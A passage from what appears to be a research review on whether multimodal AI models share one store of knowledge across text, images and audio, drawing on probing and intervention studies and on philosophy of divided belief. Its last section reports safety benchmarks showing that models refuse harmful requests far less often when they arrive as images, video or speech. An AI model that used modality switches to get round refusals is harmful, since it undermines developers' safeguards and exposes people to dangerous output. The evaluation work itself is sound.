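Aerni and colleagues compare modal aphasia with optic aphasia, a condition in which people can recognise an object by sight but can't name it. Someone with this condition still seems to have some idea what a comb is, especially if they pick it up and use it. There is much less evidence that a model knows the number if it can only draw the 10. The more ways it can use the number, the better the case for calling this a belief. For example, it might reject a picture of the jersey with a 7, or add Arvenbrock's number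 to another player's. A fact that affects only drawings meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use in a limited way.

GLM-Omni got none of the jersey numbers right when it answered directly, but it got 36% right after drawing the jerseys. For those jerseys, the model could state the fact if it had time to make a picture first. Some people likewise have to sketch a route before they can say where to turn, and we would still say they know the way. Whether the model counts as believing the fact therefore depends partly on the settings people use.

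Researchers would have to repeat the typed question and report what the model wrote as well as whether it was right, because two different failures would both score close to 0%. A model that keeps writing "7" contradicts its own drawings, while one whose written answers range from 0 to 99 can't retrieve the number in text.

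## Finding where the answers diverge inside the model

If a model consistently gives one answer to text and a conflicting answer to images, it may have stored two versions of a fact, or one version that it retrieves only from text. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to examine the model's hidden states. They can do this only with models whose parameters are public, and most of the studies below used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The largest commercial models may work differently.

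### What the tools can prove

- Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. It is a·b ÷ (|a| |b|), which gives 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It can show that a model represents the word "apple" and a photograph of an apple in a similar way, but not that the model uses the similarity.
- A linear probe predicts something from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. If it succeeds, the information is there in a simple form. The model may still ignore it.
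- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of hidden states, such as those for the words of a typed question and for the same words spoken. Researchers make a table for each set showing how similar every position is to every other, centre the tables, and take the cosine similarity between them. Because CKA compares only the patterns within each set, speech and text can score 1 while lying in entirely separate regions.
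- An intervention changes a hidden state while the model is running, to see whether the answer changes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes copying a state from a run in which the model followed the image into one in which it followed its prior. If the model then calls a blue strawberry blue instead of red, the copied state carried the evidence that decided the answer.

Only an intervention can show that a hidden state affects the answer, but a large enough one can put the model into a state it would never reach on its own.

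### Similar representations and matching answers

In REST, van Sprang and colleagues looked for a link between hidden states and consistency. They gave the open models 1,000 photographs, the words for the objects in them, and pictures of those words. They averaged the hidden states for each item into one vector and checked how often a photograph's vector was closer to its own word than to the other 999. They repeated this in the other direction and for the pictures of words, and used the score from each model's highest-scoring layer. Models with higher scores gave matching answers in REST more often.

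Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that inconsistency arises when text and images occupy distinct regions of the representation space. Their score doesn't measure this separation, because it depends on which word is nearest, so a model could get a perfect score even if every photograph were far from every word. General ability could also explain the correlation. The open models range from DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, which can hardly solve the problems in any format, to Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A better-trained model may match pictures to words more accurately and also answer more consistently across formats.

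To test for a cause, van Sprang and colleagues propose making a model's representations more similar and checking whether its consistency rises. Nobody seems to have done exactly this, but two related attempts are discouraging. Hsu and colleagues adjusted Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states for speech so that their averages and spread matched those for text. Its accuracy on spoken reasoning questions fell from 62.3% to 46.8% with the adjustment at the input, and to 61.2% with it at the last layer. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, tried two published methods for closing the representation gap, and neither made much difference to accuracy or to how evenly a model relied on its inputs. These adjustments are crude, and training might do better, but the results suggest that the distance between modalities' representations isn't enough to explain why the answers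 differ.

### Images and words from the first layer

Several earlier studies found that images and text align only in the middle and late layers. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found alignment much earlier in Gemma 3 4B. They took the hidden state for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average for 100 other words, which left a direction specific to Jupiter. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image until the image's hidden states at the same layer pointed in that direction. Finally, they asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

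If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, the model's representation of the word must match something about the planet's appearance. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities, roughly 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. It had a hint naming the category, which helps a lot with seasons because there are only four. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. It recognised almost none of the famous people or nationalities, but that doesn't show their representations are unaligned, since the search for a suitable image may have failed.

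Some of the images showed the concept's written name instead of a picture of it. The model had therefore begun to connect typed words with images of words by layer 1, although it receives the two in different forms.

The method stopped working in Gemma's middle layers, where GPT-5 recognised almost nothing. In a separate test with photographs of apples and oranges, the words "apple" and "orange" were both more similar to random noise than to either fruit in those layers. InternVL3 8B showed no such drop. The right matches returned in Gemma's later layers, so the model had kept the connection between the words and the pictures. A low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost that connection.

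A model can also align images and text early but combine them later. Harwath and colleagues found that Gemma 4 12B mostly keeps them separate for its first 12 layers, and Vankadaru and DuTell found that evidence from an image reaches the answer position more than halfway through the network. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay in PaliGemma, a small vision-language model with 18 layers. The model's hidden states for images changed little from layer to layer, and attention to them from the answer position peaked at layer 16.

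Shanbhag and colleagues also copied image states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17. This barely changed the model's output, while doing the same with text states changed it completely. They conclude that the model hardly transforms images as it processes them. But the comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because the text states included the one the model computes its answer from, so overwriting them was bound to disrupt the output. The copied image states also had only a few layers left to affect the output, and copying them into the middle layers had a larger effect.

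This delay could make facts harder to retrieve from images. Shanbhag and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model recalls many facts in its early layers, before it has identified what an image shows. A model might then recognise a landmark in a photograph but fail to recall who built it, even though it would answer correctly if the user typed the landmark's name.

### Speech and text separate late

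Hsu and colleagues traced spoken and typed versions of the same questions through four open speech models. They paired each piece of a typed word with a slice of the recording, then used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity, to compare speech at every layer with text at every layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech in about the first ten of the 28 layers did not resemble text at any layer. From layers 10 to 21, it closely resembled text.

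Hsu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a linear probe on the model's activations to identify which of 34 subjects an exam question belonged to. At the input, the probe was right 13% of the time for spoken questions and 48% for typed ones. By layer 10, it was right about 70% of the time for both.

The evidence that the two representations match in more detail is weaker. The researchers used the hidden states themselves to decide which slice of sound went with which word, which could create some of the alignment they measured. Shuffling the word order weakened the alignment in both models they checked, so the pairing doesn't explain all of it. But when they compared whole questions, using only the last position of each, similarity rose barely more for matching questions than for different questions on the same subject. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from the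 topic or type of question.

To find where the answers diverge, Hsu and colleagues applied the model's final word-picking step to the hidden state at each layer, which roughly shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. They then calculated the margin, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, averaged over layers 23 to 28. The margin was 0.14 higher for text on the 233 questions that Qwen2.5-Omni got right only as text, and 0.23 higher for speech on the 107 it got right only as speech.

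Some difference is unsurprising, because the researchers had grouped the questions by which version the model got right. But the difference appears surprisingly late, after the layers where speech and text look most alike. The method may partly explain this timing, because the final word-picking step is poorly suited to reading early layers, as Wybitul and colleagues point out about earlier studies. Using probes trained separately for each layer, Cho and Park could read much of Qwen2.5-Omni's answer to different questions by layer 15 or 19. So the answers to speech and text may start to diverge somewhat before layer 23.

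Hsu and colleagues also looked at attention, which determines how much each position draws on the others. In the last six layers, Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention over 3.7 times as many positions for speech as for text, though recordings take up more positions to begin with. When the researchers concentrated this attention on fewer parts of the recording, the model favoured one answer more strongly, but not necessarily the right one, and the odds between the two answers changed by at most about 3%. The experiment doesn't show that attention in the late layers causes the gap between speech and text.

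In the experiment, Qwen2.5-Omni had to answer with an X or a Y, and the researchers swapped which letter stood for which answer. Depending on the order of the instructions, the model gave the same underlying answer after the swap on 70% or 85% of typed questions, but only 60% or 74% of spoken ones. Random guessing would give 50%. Many of its answers to spoken questions were therefore too inconsistent to count as beliefs that conflict with its answers to text.

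The problem also occurs in different places in different models. MiniCPM-o resembled Qwen2.5-Omni, but in Qwen2-Audio, speech representations were not much like text representations at any layer. Qwen2-Audio's score also fell 43 points when exam questions were spoken. Making its speech representations more like text might help, whereas in Qwen2.5-Omni, the step that seems to need improvement is turning similar representations into the same answer.

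### A subspace that carries the answer

In November 2026, Cho and Park published the most direct attempt so far to find disagreement inside omni models. They used each of the three models with both sets of XModBench questions for which they had counted mismatched answers to sounds and images.

Cho and Park first recorded the hidden state at the position where the model picks its answer. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict which letter the model would choose, whether or not it was right. The probe has a set of weights for each of the four letters, but only the differences between the letters' scores matter, so three directions are enough. They call these three directions the answer subspace. At the last layer, the model's choice could be read from this subspace 94% to 99.7% of the time.

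The subspace encodes the letter of the answer, something like "choose B", rather than its content, such as "the sound is coming from the left". When Cho and Park shuffled the options, the models most often followed the text of their earlier answer, but sometimes they kept the same letter or moved to a third one. The subspace matched the new choice about 95% to 99% of the time.

Next, they removed the answer subspace from the hidden states and trained another probe on what remained. This probe used the audio and image states together to predict whether the model's two answers would differ. It was right 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most of the information it used was in two directions. The same kind of probe trained on the answer subspace instead was right only 50% to 65% of the time.

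Cho and Park's conclusion that information about disagreement lies mainly outside the answer subspace holds only for linear probes, which are poor at telling whether two things match. If two options are coded +1 and −1, matching answers are (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and conflicting answers are (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). Any weighted sum of the two codes averages zero over the matching pairs and also over the conflicting pairs, so it can't separate agreement from disagreement. Reading both letters from the answer subspace and comparing them would be at least 88% accurate at detecting disagreement.

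The two extra directions must therefore reflect something else that correlates with disagreement. Cho and Park suggest it could be the difficulty or ambiguity of the question. They rule out a constant offset between audio and images. The hidden states reveal perfectly which modality the model received, but subtracting the average difference between the modalities hardly affected the probe. This is further evidence that the representation gap alone does not explain the inconsistency.

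### Creating disagreement

Cho and Park then shifted the hidden states about three quarters of the way through each model. In the answer subspace, they moved the state from the region for the current letter towards the region for another. They made shifts of comparable size along the two directions that predict disagreement and along two random directions. They also took questions on which the audio and image answers had matched, and shifted the answer subspace either in one modality or in both. Averaged over the six combinations, their results were:

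| Size of shift, in standard deviations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by a shift in the answer subspace | 7% | 16% | 46% | 77% | 95% |
| Answers changed by a shift in the disagreement directions | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Answers changed by a shift in random directions | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Matching answers that came to differ, one modality shifted | 2% | 6% | 38% | 72% | 92% |
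| Matching answers that came to differ, both shifted | 9% | 22% | 35% | 32% | 13% |

With the largest shift, moving only one modality created disagreement on 77% to 100% of questions, depending on the combination, while moving both created it on 5% to 25%. The directions that best predicted disagreement had no more influence than random ones. A probe can therefore find a reliable sign of disagreement that does not help cause it, at least in response to shifts of this kind.

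The same large shift usually moved the audio and image answers to the same new letter. This is more informative than the finding that changing one of two matching answers makes them differ, which is expected. "Choose B" seems to have much the same internal form whatever the question's modality, so these models don't have entirely separate systems for answering questions about sounds and pictures.

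However, Cho and Park needed shifts more than ten times the natural distance between states to create disagreement reliably. When a model's audio and image answers naturally differed, the two states were typically only 2 to 3 standard deviations apart in the answer subspace, and shifts of 2 standard deviations changed just 7% of answers. Deleting the subspace changed at most 9 of 240 answers. At that depth, the subspace may be more like a running record of the model's current choice, which later layers can restore from information elsewhere.

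The experiment shows one way to create disagreement, but not how it normally arises. All three models also had to pick a letter immediately. When a model writes out its reasoning first, an earlier step, such as naming an instrument or copying a number, may decide the answer. Examining the model's internal state just before the final letter would then reveal little about where the error occurred.

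Repairing a natural error would be stronger evidence. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for a different inconsistency, in which a model answers correctly when the image comes before the question but not after it. The researchers copied hidden states from the successful run into the failed one. In InternVL2-8B, copying them before layer 17 rarely helped, but the share of errors repaired rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then levelled off. The sharp rise in a narrow band of middle layers is the important result, because copying a late state may just transfer a finished answer.

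A researcher could use the same method on a claim that a model reliably calls true in text and false in a picture. They would copy the model's state at the answer position from the text run into the image run, one layer at a time. If copying the state from a layer before the answer becomes readable corrected the image run's answer, the disagreement would come from what the model had retrieved by that layer rather than from its final choice between the options.

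### Information the model has but doesn't use

An and colleagues argue that omni models often perceive something in a recording or image but fail to use it until they have put it into words. The researchers compared the last-layer hidden states of each input with those of the model's response. The states for text were closer to those of the response than the states for images or sounds were. The models also attended far more to text, even when it had nothing to do with the question.

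The researchers then masked parts of the images and recordings. The models could still answer questions about what the inputs contained, but they did worse on reasoning questions, especially when the parts most similar to the response were masked. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models have knowledge they don't use, because reasoning questions are harder, and images and recordings contain so much repetition that a model can often identify their content from the parts that remain.

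A better test is to have the model describe a recording or image in words, then answer the question using both the description and the original input. The description adds no outside information. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.7% on OmniBench and from 39.2% to 45.7% on WorldSense, two tests that combine sound and vision. On questions involving music, sound events and speech, Gemma-4-E4B improved from 27.1% to 40.5%. When it instead reasoned a second time about its first answer, it reached only 31.4%, so extra reasoning doesn't explain most of the improvement.

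These gains fit the earlier results in which models did better after transcribing a picture or reasoning in writing before they drew. They are also better explained by a model failing to retrieve usable information it has than by it holding two conflicting versions. But Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention more widely over the recording while writing the description, so it may also have picked up details that it missed when it answered directly.

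The models also missed some audio content entirely. Accurate audio descriptions supplied by the researchers raised accuracy by 13 points, while the models' own descriptions raised it by at most 8. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the original recording or image and left only the model's description, because the description omitted information the model needed.

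## Judging whether there is one shared model of the world

A model can give matching answers to text and images because it uses the same stored information for both, or because it learned the same fact separately for each. Neither matching nor mismatched answers are enough to show whether the information is shared.

A world model here means stored information about what the world is like, independent of whether a question arrives as text, image or audio. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version, in which the world is a series of events that people can observe as pixels, sounds or words, and a world model captures how probable those events are, however people observe them. (Researchers also use the term for a network that predicts how a scene will change, as in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026).) To test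 whether a multimodal model shares one world model across modalities, researchers can change a stored fact and check whether the model's answers change in every modality.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose a model has learned from pictures that Arvenbrock wears number 10. It may store the number once but retrieve it more easily when drawing than when writing. If so, its written answers to matched questions should be mostly omissions and guesses, and help such as time to reason should close the gap between writing and drawing. Practice at stating some facts learned from pictures should make other such facts available in text. Changing the stored record should change both the model's drawings and its written answers.

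Alternatively, the model may have several stores of knowledge that are only partly linked. It could then consistently give one answer to text and a different one to pictures, and reasoning wouldn't reliably reconcile them. A fact taught in one modality would reach another only where a link exists, and correcting it in text could leave the old version in place for pictures. Changing the components that handle pictures should not affect the model's answers to text.

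The model may instead have no stable record and assemble each answer from cues in the prompt. If so, rewording a question should change the model's answers about as often as switching modality does. It should also fail reworded questions even in the modality where it learned the fact, and the effect of changing a hidden state should depend heavily on the prompt.

Different hypotheses may hold for different parts of a model's knowledge. For example, a model could have one record of what a dog is and two records of a particular person's name.

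### Whether separately trained models converge

The most ambitious argument for a shared world model is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues propose that as AI models grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on the same statistical picture of reality, whichever modality they learn from. They argue that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find them. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text compared to the shadows that prisoners see instead of real things.

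The theoretical argument is about which things occur together. Some models learn vectors whose similarity reflects how much more often two things appear together than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dogs appear in 2% of scenes, leads in 1%, and both in 0.5%. If dogs and leads appeared independently, they would occur together in only 0.02% of scenes. They occur together 25 times as often as that, so the model should place them close together. If every scene had exactly one description and every description fitted exactly one scene, these probabilities would be the same in pictures and in text, and a model trained on either would learn the same similarities.

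Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't strictly apply to real captions, which leave things out and fit many pictures. Their result for colours was still encouraging, because the similarities between colours learned from images roughly matched those learned from text, and both resembled human colour perception.

Huh and colleagues also tested real models, giving 1,024 Wikipedia images to image models and the captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. More capable language models had more overlap with image models, but the highest average overlap was 0.16, where 1 means identical lists and random lists would score about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

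Some of the other evidence for convergence is an artifact of how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives higher scores to models with longer vectors, even when their representations are unrelated. Models with more layers also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. This reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45.

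The overlap between nearest neighbours persisted, with a correlation still near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They say this result "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that even this agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024, so two models can agree just by grouping cars with cars. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, an image model might now pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption naming the same model of car. Pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. A smaller test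 with sounds and text showed the same kind of drop.

A caption rarely mentions a car's pose, so some of this drop is unsurprising. Koepke and colleagues therefore tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement stopped improving between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, it reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two image models. They also found that, contrary to the original trend, recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agree more with image models.

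This matters because many beliefs are about fine detail. A jersey with a 10 and a jersey with a 7 would have nearly the same neighbours, so two models could agree on a jersey's neighbours even if one read its number as 10 and the other as 7.

Similarity also can't settle what a representation is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. A hidden state that responds to dogs and to some wolves could stand for "dog" or for "dog or wolf", and finding a similar state in another model doesn't show which. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different modalities may share a structure of meanings but rejects the further claim that they converge on the structure of reality. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models converge on the structure of language instead, partly because representations are more similar among language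 models than among models of other modalities.

All this evidence compares separately trained models. The modalities of a single omni model share a language backbone, so it could have one store of knowledge even if separate models never converge.

### A shared hub inside one model

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model maps different kinds of input into one shared space in its middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. The idea comes from a theory of the brain in which regions for sight, hearing and other senses connect to a central hub for meaning.

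In two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, the hidden states for an image were more similar to those for its own caption than to those for other captions. SALMONN, which takes audio and text, showed the same pattern for sounds and their labels. When LLaVA processed patches of plain colour, the word closest to the hidden state named the colour in just over 20% of cases at best.

The researchers then used words to change the models' answers about pictures and sounds. They gave Chameleon pictures containing two colours and replaced the hidden states for one of them with a vector made from the name of a new colour. At the best layer, Chameleon's answers included both the new colour and the unaltered one in more than 80% of 48 cases. The researchers also asked SALMONN whether the animal in a recording was a mammal, while shifting its hidden states from the name of that animal towards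 the name of another. As the shift grew, SALMONN's answers increasingly matched the other animal. This result is more informative because the model had to use information about the animal instead of repeating the inserted word.

These experiments show that the models can use word vectors placed among the hidden states for a picture or a sound. They are weaker evidence that the models turn pictures and sounds into such vectors themselves, since a backbone trained on words might respond to a word vector wherever it appears. A test in the other direction, using states from a photograph to change the answer to a typed question, would help. Colours and animals are also simple concepts, and a model could share those between modalities while storing particular facts separately for each. All the models tested are small and now old.

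Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared the components that three vision-language models use for the same task in text and in images. The tasks included counting objects in a list or a picture, and recalling a fact about a landmark or person from a name or a photograph. For each version of each task, the researchers searched for a circuit, the smallest set of components that could account for at least 80% of the model's performance. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components.

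Separate components can still do the same job. The parts of the two circuits that processed the question could largely replace each other, as could the parts that produced the answer, but the parts that processed the list or the picture could not. The hidden states for a picture came to resemble those for text only in later layers, too late to have much influence on the rest of the computation. When the researchers copied these states back into earlier layers, the performance gap between text and images shrank by about a third on average. This supports the idea of a shared store that pictures reach too late, although about two thirds of the gap remained. It also fits the suggestion by Shanbhag and colleagues that fact recall may begin before a model has identified what an image shows.

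### Testing the predictions

The table sets each prediction against one of the most relevant results.

| | One store, unequal access | Several linked stores | Answers assembled from cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched questions** | Supported: Sun and colleagues closed nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on word problems by training it to reason from pictures | Weakly supported: in Cho and Park's test, MiniCPM-o 4.5 gave fairly stable answers that often differed between sounds and pictures | Supported for some models: Gemma-4-E4B changed most of its answers about positions and movement when Cho and Park shuffled the options |
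| **Facts taught in one modality** | Mixed: after practice on other facts, SenseNova-U1 could state badge shapes that Li and colleagues had shown it only in pictures, but not jersey numbers | Supported: Gemma 3 mostly kept the old names for photographs after Wen and colleagues taught it new ones from descriptions | Partly supported: the facts that Gao and colleagues edited often reverted when a model used its own words |
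| **Interventions on hidden states** | Supported for simple concepts: Wu and colleagues used colour words to change what Chameleon reported in pictures | Mixed: Nikankin and colleagues found mostly separate components but could swap many of them | Weakly contradicted: the same large shift usually moved Cho and Park's sound and picture answers to the same letter |

When a model can't answer in one medium, we can't tell whether it has one store of knowledge or several. When SenseNova-U1 draws a jersey number correctly but can't write it, the model may have trouble reaching a shared record, or the record may be in a store that its text answers never use. If a model consistently gives conflicting answers in different media, a single store is much harder to believe. Gemma 3's two sets of names are the clearest example.

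But that experiment used brief extra training, and Wen and colleagues also found that facts learned this way can be poorly connected even within text. Facts that appear in many forms during a model's main training may be better connected.

For familiar concepts and ordinary reasoning, a single store with unequal access explains the results best. Models often do better after they describe a picture or write out their reasoning, though neither step gives them new information about the world. For specific facts that a model has met in only one form, partly linked stores explain the results at least as well. Cues explain many of the disagreements in weaker models, but they can't fully explain those in stronger ones. Smolin and Wilder could predict capable models' answers to differently worded prompts from one hidden number per case, which would be surprising if each prompt produced its answer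 independently.

Measuring how quickly a model learns would help distinguish the first two hypotheses. Li and colleagues cite a study in which learning to generate images of a concept helped a model learn that concept faster from labelled examples. A researcher could teach two copies of a model to state the jersey numbers in text, one that already draws the numbers correctly and one trained on pictures with the wrong numbers. If the first copy needs fewer examples, then it can use something it learned from drawing when it answers in text, even though it couldn't state the numbers before.

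### Divided belief

Philosophers have described people whose beliefs are split in a similar way. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled having thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that they belonged to different fragments, each consistent in itself, and that different fragments guided his actions in different situations, but never all of them at once.

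The account also explains how Lewis could hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything, even though in standard logic anything follows from contradictory premises. On his view, people draw conclusions within a fragment and don't automatically combine premises from different fragments.

Gemma 3's two names for one person are a fairly good example of this. Under the working definition of belief, the model does not believe that either name is correct. Lewis's account would allow it to hold both beliefs, one guiding its answers about photographs and the other its answers about descriptions. A user would then need to know both what the model believes and which tasks each belief guides.

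The two names contradict each other only if the model treats the photograph and the description as being of the same person. Before the new training, this copy could name most of the people from descriptions, so it had linked photograph and description for them. A researcher could look for the conflict among those people.

Andy Egan argued in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that a divided mind can be better than a unified one, even for someone with unlimited time to think. Suppose people automatically believe what they seem to see and reject it only later if it turns out to be wrong. If every new belief immediately affected all the others, one misleading glimpse could do a lot of harm. Keeping the new belief in a separate fragment limits the damage until the person has checked it.

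This benefit mostly doesn't apply to models in ordinary use, because a misleading picture doesn't change a model's parameters and its effect usually ends with the conversation. It could matter in training, where a mislabelled image might do less harm if it changed only the answers to similar images. But a developer correcting a dangerous error would want the correction to affect other answers too.

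People can also repair a division in their beliefs once they notice it. Lewis, for example, came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. If a user shows a model the photograph and the description together, the model may detect that it gives two names for the same person and choose one. But unless someone trains the model on the result or gives it a lasting memory, it will give the same two names in the next conversation.

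The idea of fragments explains nothing if every inconsistent answer counts as evidence of another fragment. To support the idea, a model's answers should be stable and fit together across the tasks that a fragment is supposed to guide. If the answers change whenever someone reorders the options, cues in the prompt are a better explanation.

### What optic aphasia can show

Someone with optic aphasia may look at a comb, mime combing their hair, and fail to find the word. They can often say "comb" once they hold it or hear someone describe it. The word and the knowledge of what combs are for have survived, but the route from sight to the name fails. A doctor who tested them only by showing them objects to name could easily conclude that they had lost knowledge they still have.

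In semantic dementia, by contrast, people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, and the loss tends to show however someone tests them. Comparing results across tests is useful for models too. GLM-Omni failed to give some jersey numbers in text but could give them after drawing a picture, so it wasn't missing those facts. If a model fails to give a fact in every test researchers try, missing knowledge is the more likely explanation, although they may not have tried the right test.

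The parallel that Aerni and colleagues draw between optic aphasia and modal aphasia is imperfect. A person with optic aphasia has trouble naming an object they can see, while a model with modal aphasia is given the name and has trouble describing what it can draw. Most people with optic aphasia could also name objects by sight until an injury or illness damaged their brain, while a model that has seen a fact only in pictures may never have learned to put it into words.

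Optic aphasia in people does not prove that a single store lies behind the failure, either. Neuropsychologists have explained it both as poor access to one store of meanings and as a broken link between separate visual and verbal stores. The brain's proposed hub is also disputed. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) describes a brain-imaging study of 33 people with semantic dementia in which one part of the supposed hub mainly supported abstract verbal meanings, while a neighbouring region supported meaning more generally. The question may be easier to settle for models than for people, because researchers can control which facts a model learns in which modality and then change its hidden states directly.

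## Testing whether safety training in text carries over to images and audio

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training uses typed text. A multimodal model built on one of these language models inherits the training. If it carries over to images and audio, the model should refuse a harmful request as readily when it is spoken or shown in an image as when it is typed. A developer who tests only typed requests will overestimate the model's safety if its refusals depend on the request being typed.

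### Scoring refusal, harm and understanding

The basic test presents the same harmful request as text, image and audio, and compares how often the model refuses. Researchers also need to score whether the answers are harmful, because a model can answer a dangerous question with harmless generalities. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL refused only 36.5% of one set of unsafe requests with images, but a safety classifier judged 86.0% of its responses harmless.

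A model can also look safe because it misunderstood the request. Suppose a model is given 100 harmful spoken requests, understands 40 of them and gives harmful answers to 20 of those. Its harmful-answer rate is 20% overall, but 50% among the requests it understood. A later version that understood speech better would give more harmful answers even if its safety training were the same.

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, therefore asked each model a separate, harmless question about what the input contained. Five language models compared its description with the original request, and the researchers counted only the requests it had understood:

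conditional harmful-answer rate = harmful answers to understood requests ÷ all understood requests

They calculated a conditional refusal rate in the same way. Like the transcription check in REST, this can't prove that the model used what it perceived. The rate can also cover different requests in each modality, for instance if a model understands only the most explicit ones as pictures. Comparing only the requests that a model understood in every modality would avoid the second problem.

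To test whether safety training carries over, researchers train separate copies of a model, each in a single modality, and then test every copy in text, images and audio. They also need to include harmless requests in each modality, because a model that has learned to refuse everything would otherwise seem to have transferred its training perfectly.

### Refusals of matched requests

Zhang and colleagues compared refusals of 972 unsafe requests, each given once as text and once as text with an image:

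| Refusal rate | Text only | Text and image | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

GPT-5.4-mini must therefore have decided differently on the two versions of at least 26% of the requests. The paired requests seem well matched, since GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash judged that 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs, respectively, had the same intent. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the drop either, because when the four open models failed to refuse a request with an image, 83% to 98% of their responses at least partly addressed it.

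The exact rates are less certain. LLaVA-1.5's 0.6% refusal rate means about six refusals, but Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere that it refused 25.4% of 772 requests from the same set, or 196. They must have prompted the model or counted refusals differently in the two tests.

Omni-SafetyBench covers more modalities. Pan and colleagues took 972 requests in eight categories, including fraud, malware and hate speech, and put each into 24 forms, making 23,328 tests. Four forms use text, an image, a video or a recording alone. The other 20 combine typed text with an image or video, with speech, or with both. The images show either a generated scene or written words, and some of the speech has background noise. Software confirmed that the written and spoken words matched the originals. Two AI models checked the generated scenes, and people decided the cases that still failed after a second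 attempt.

These are the conditional harmful-answer rates for all 11 models, with the form in which each had its lowest overall safety score:

| | One modality | Two | Three | Worst form | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 16.8% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 28.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% | 36.5% | 0.57 |
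| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% | 50.8% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 36.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 26.9% | 33.5% | 37.9% | 44.8% | 0.77 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 53.2% | 0.42 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.7% | 36.5% | 46.3% | 56.7% | 0.58 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 73.3% | 0.45 |
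| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 67.8% | 0.83 |

Every model gave harmful answers more often with three modalities than with one. Seven of the 11 did worst when a picture or video was combined with speech and text. On a sample of 500 responses, people agreed with the AI judges about harmfulness 89.6% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the largest differences. All the models are now at least a generation old. The only commercial ones are from Google, because Pan and colleagues found no others that accepted text, audio and visual input together.

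The consistency score comes from a safety score that combines the harmful-answer rate H and the refusal rate R:

safety score = (1 − H)(1 + 0.5R) ÷ 1.5

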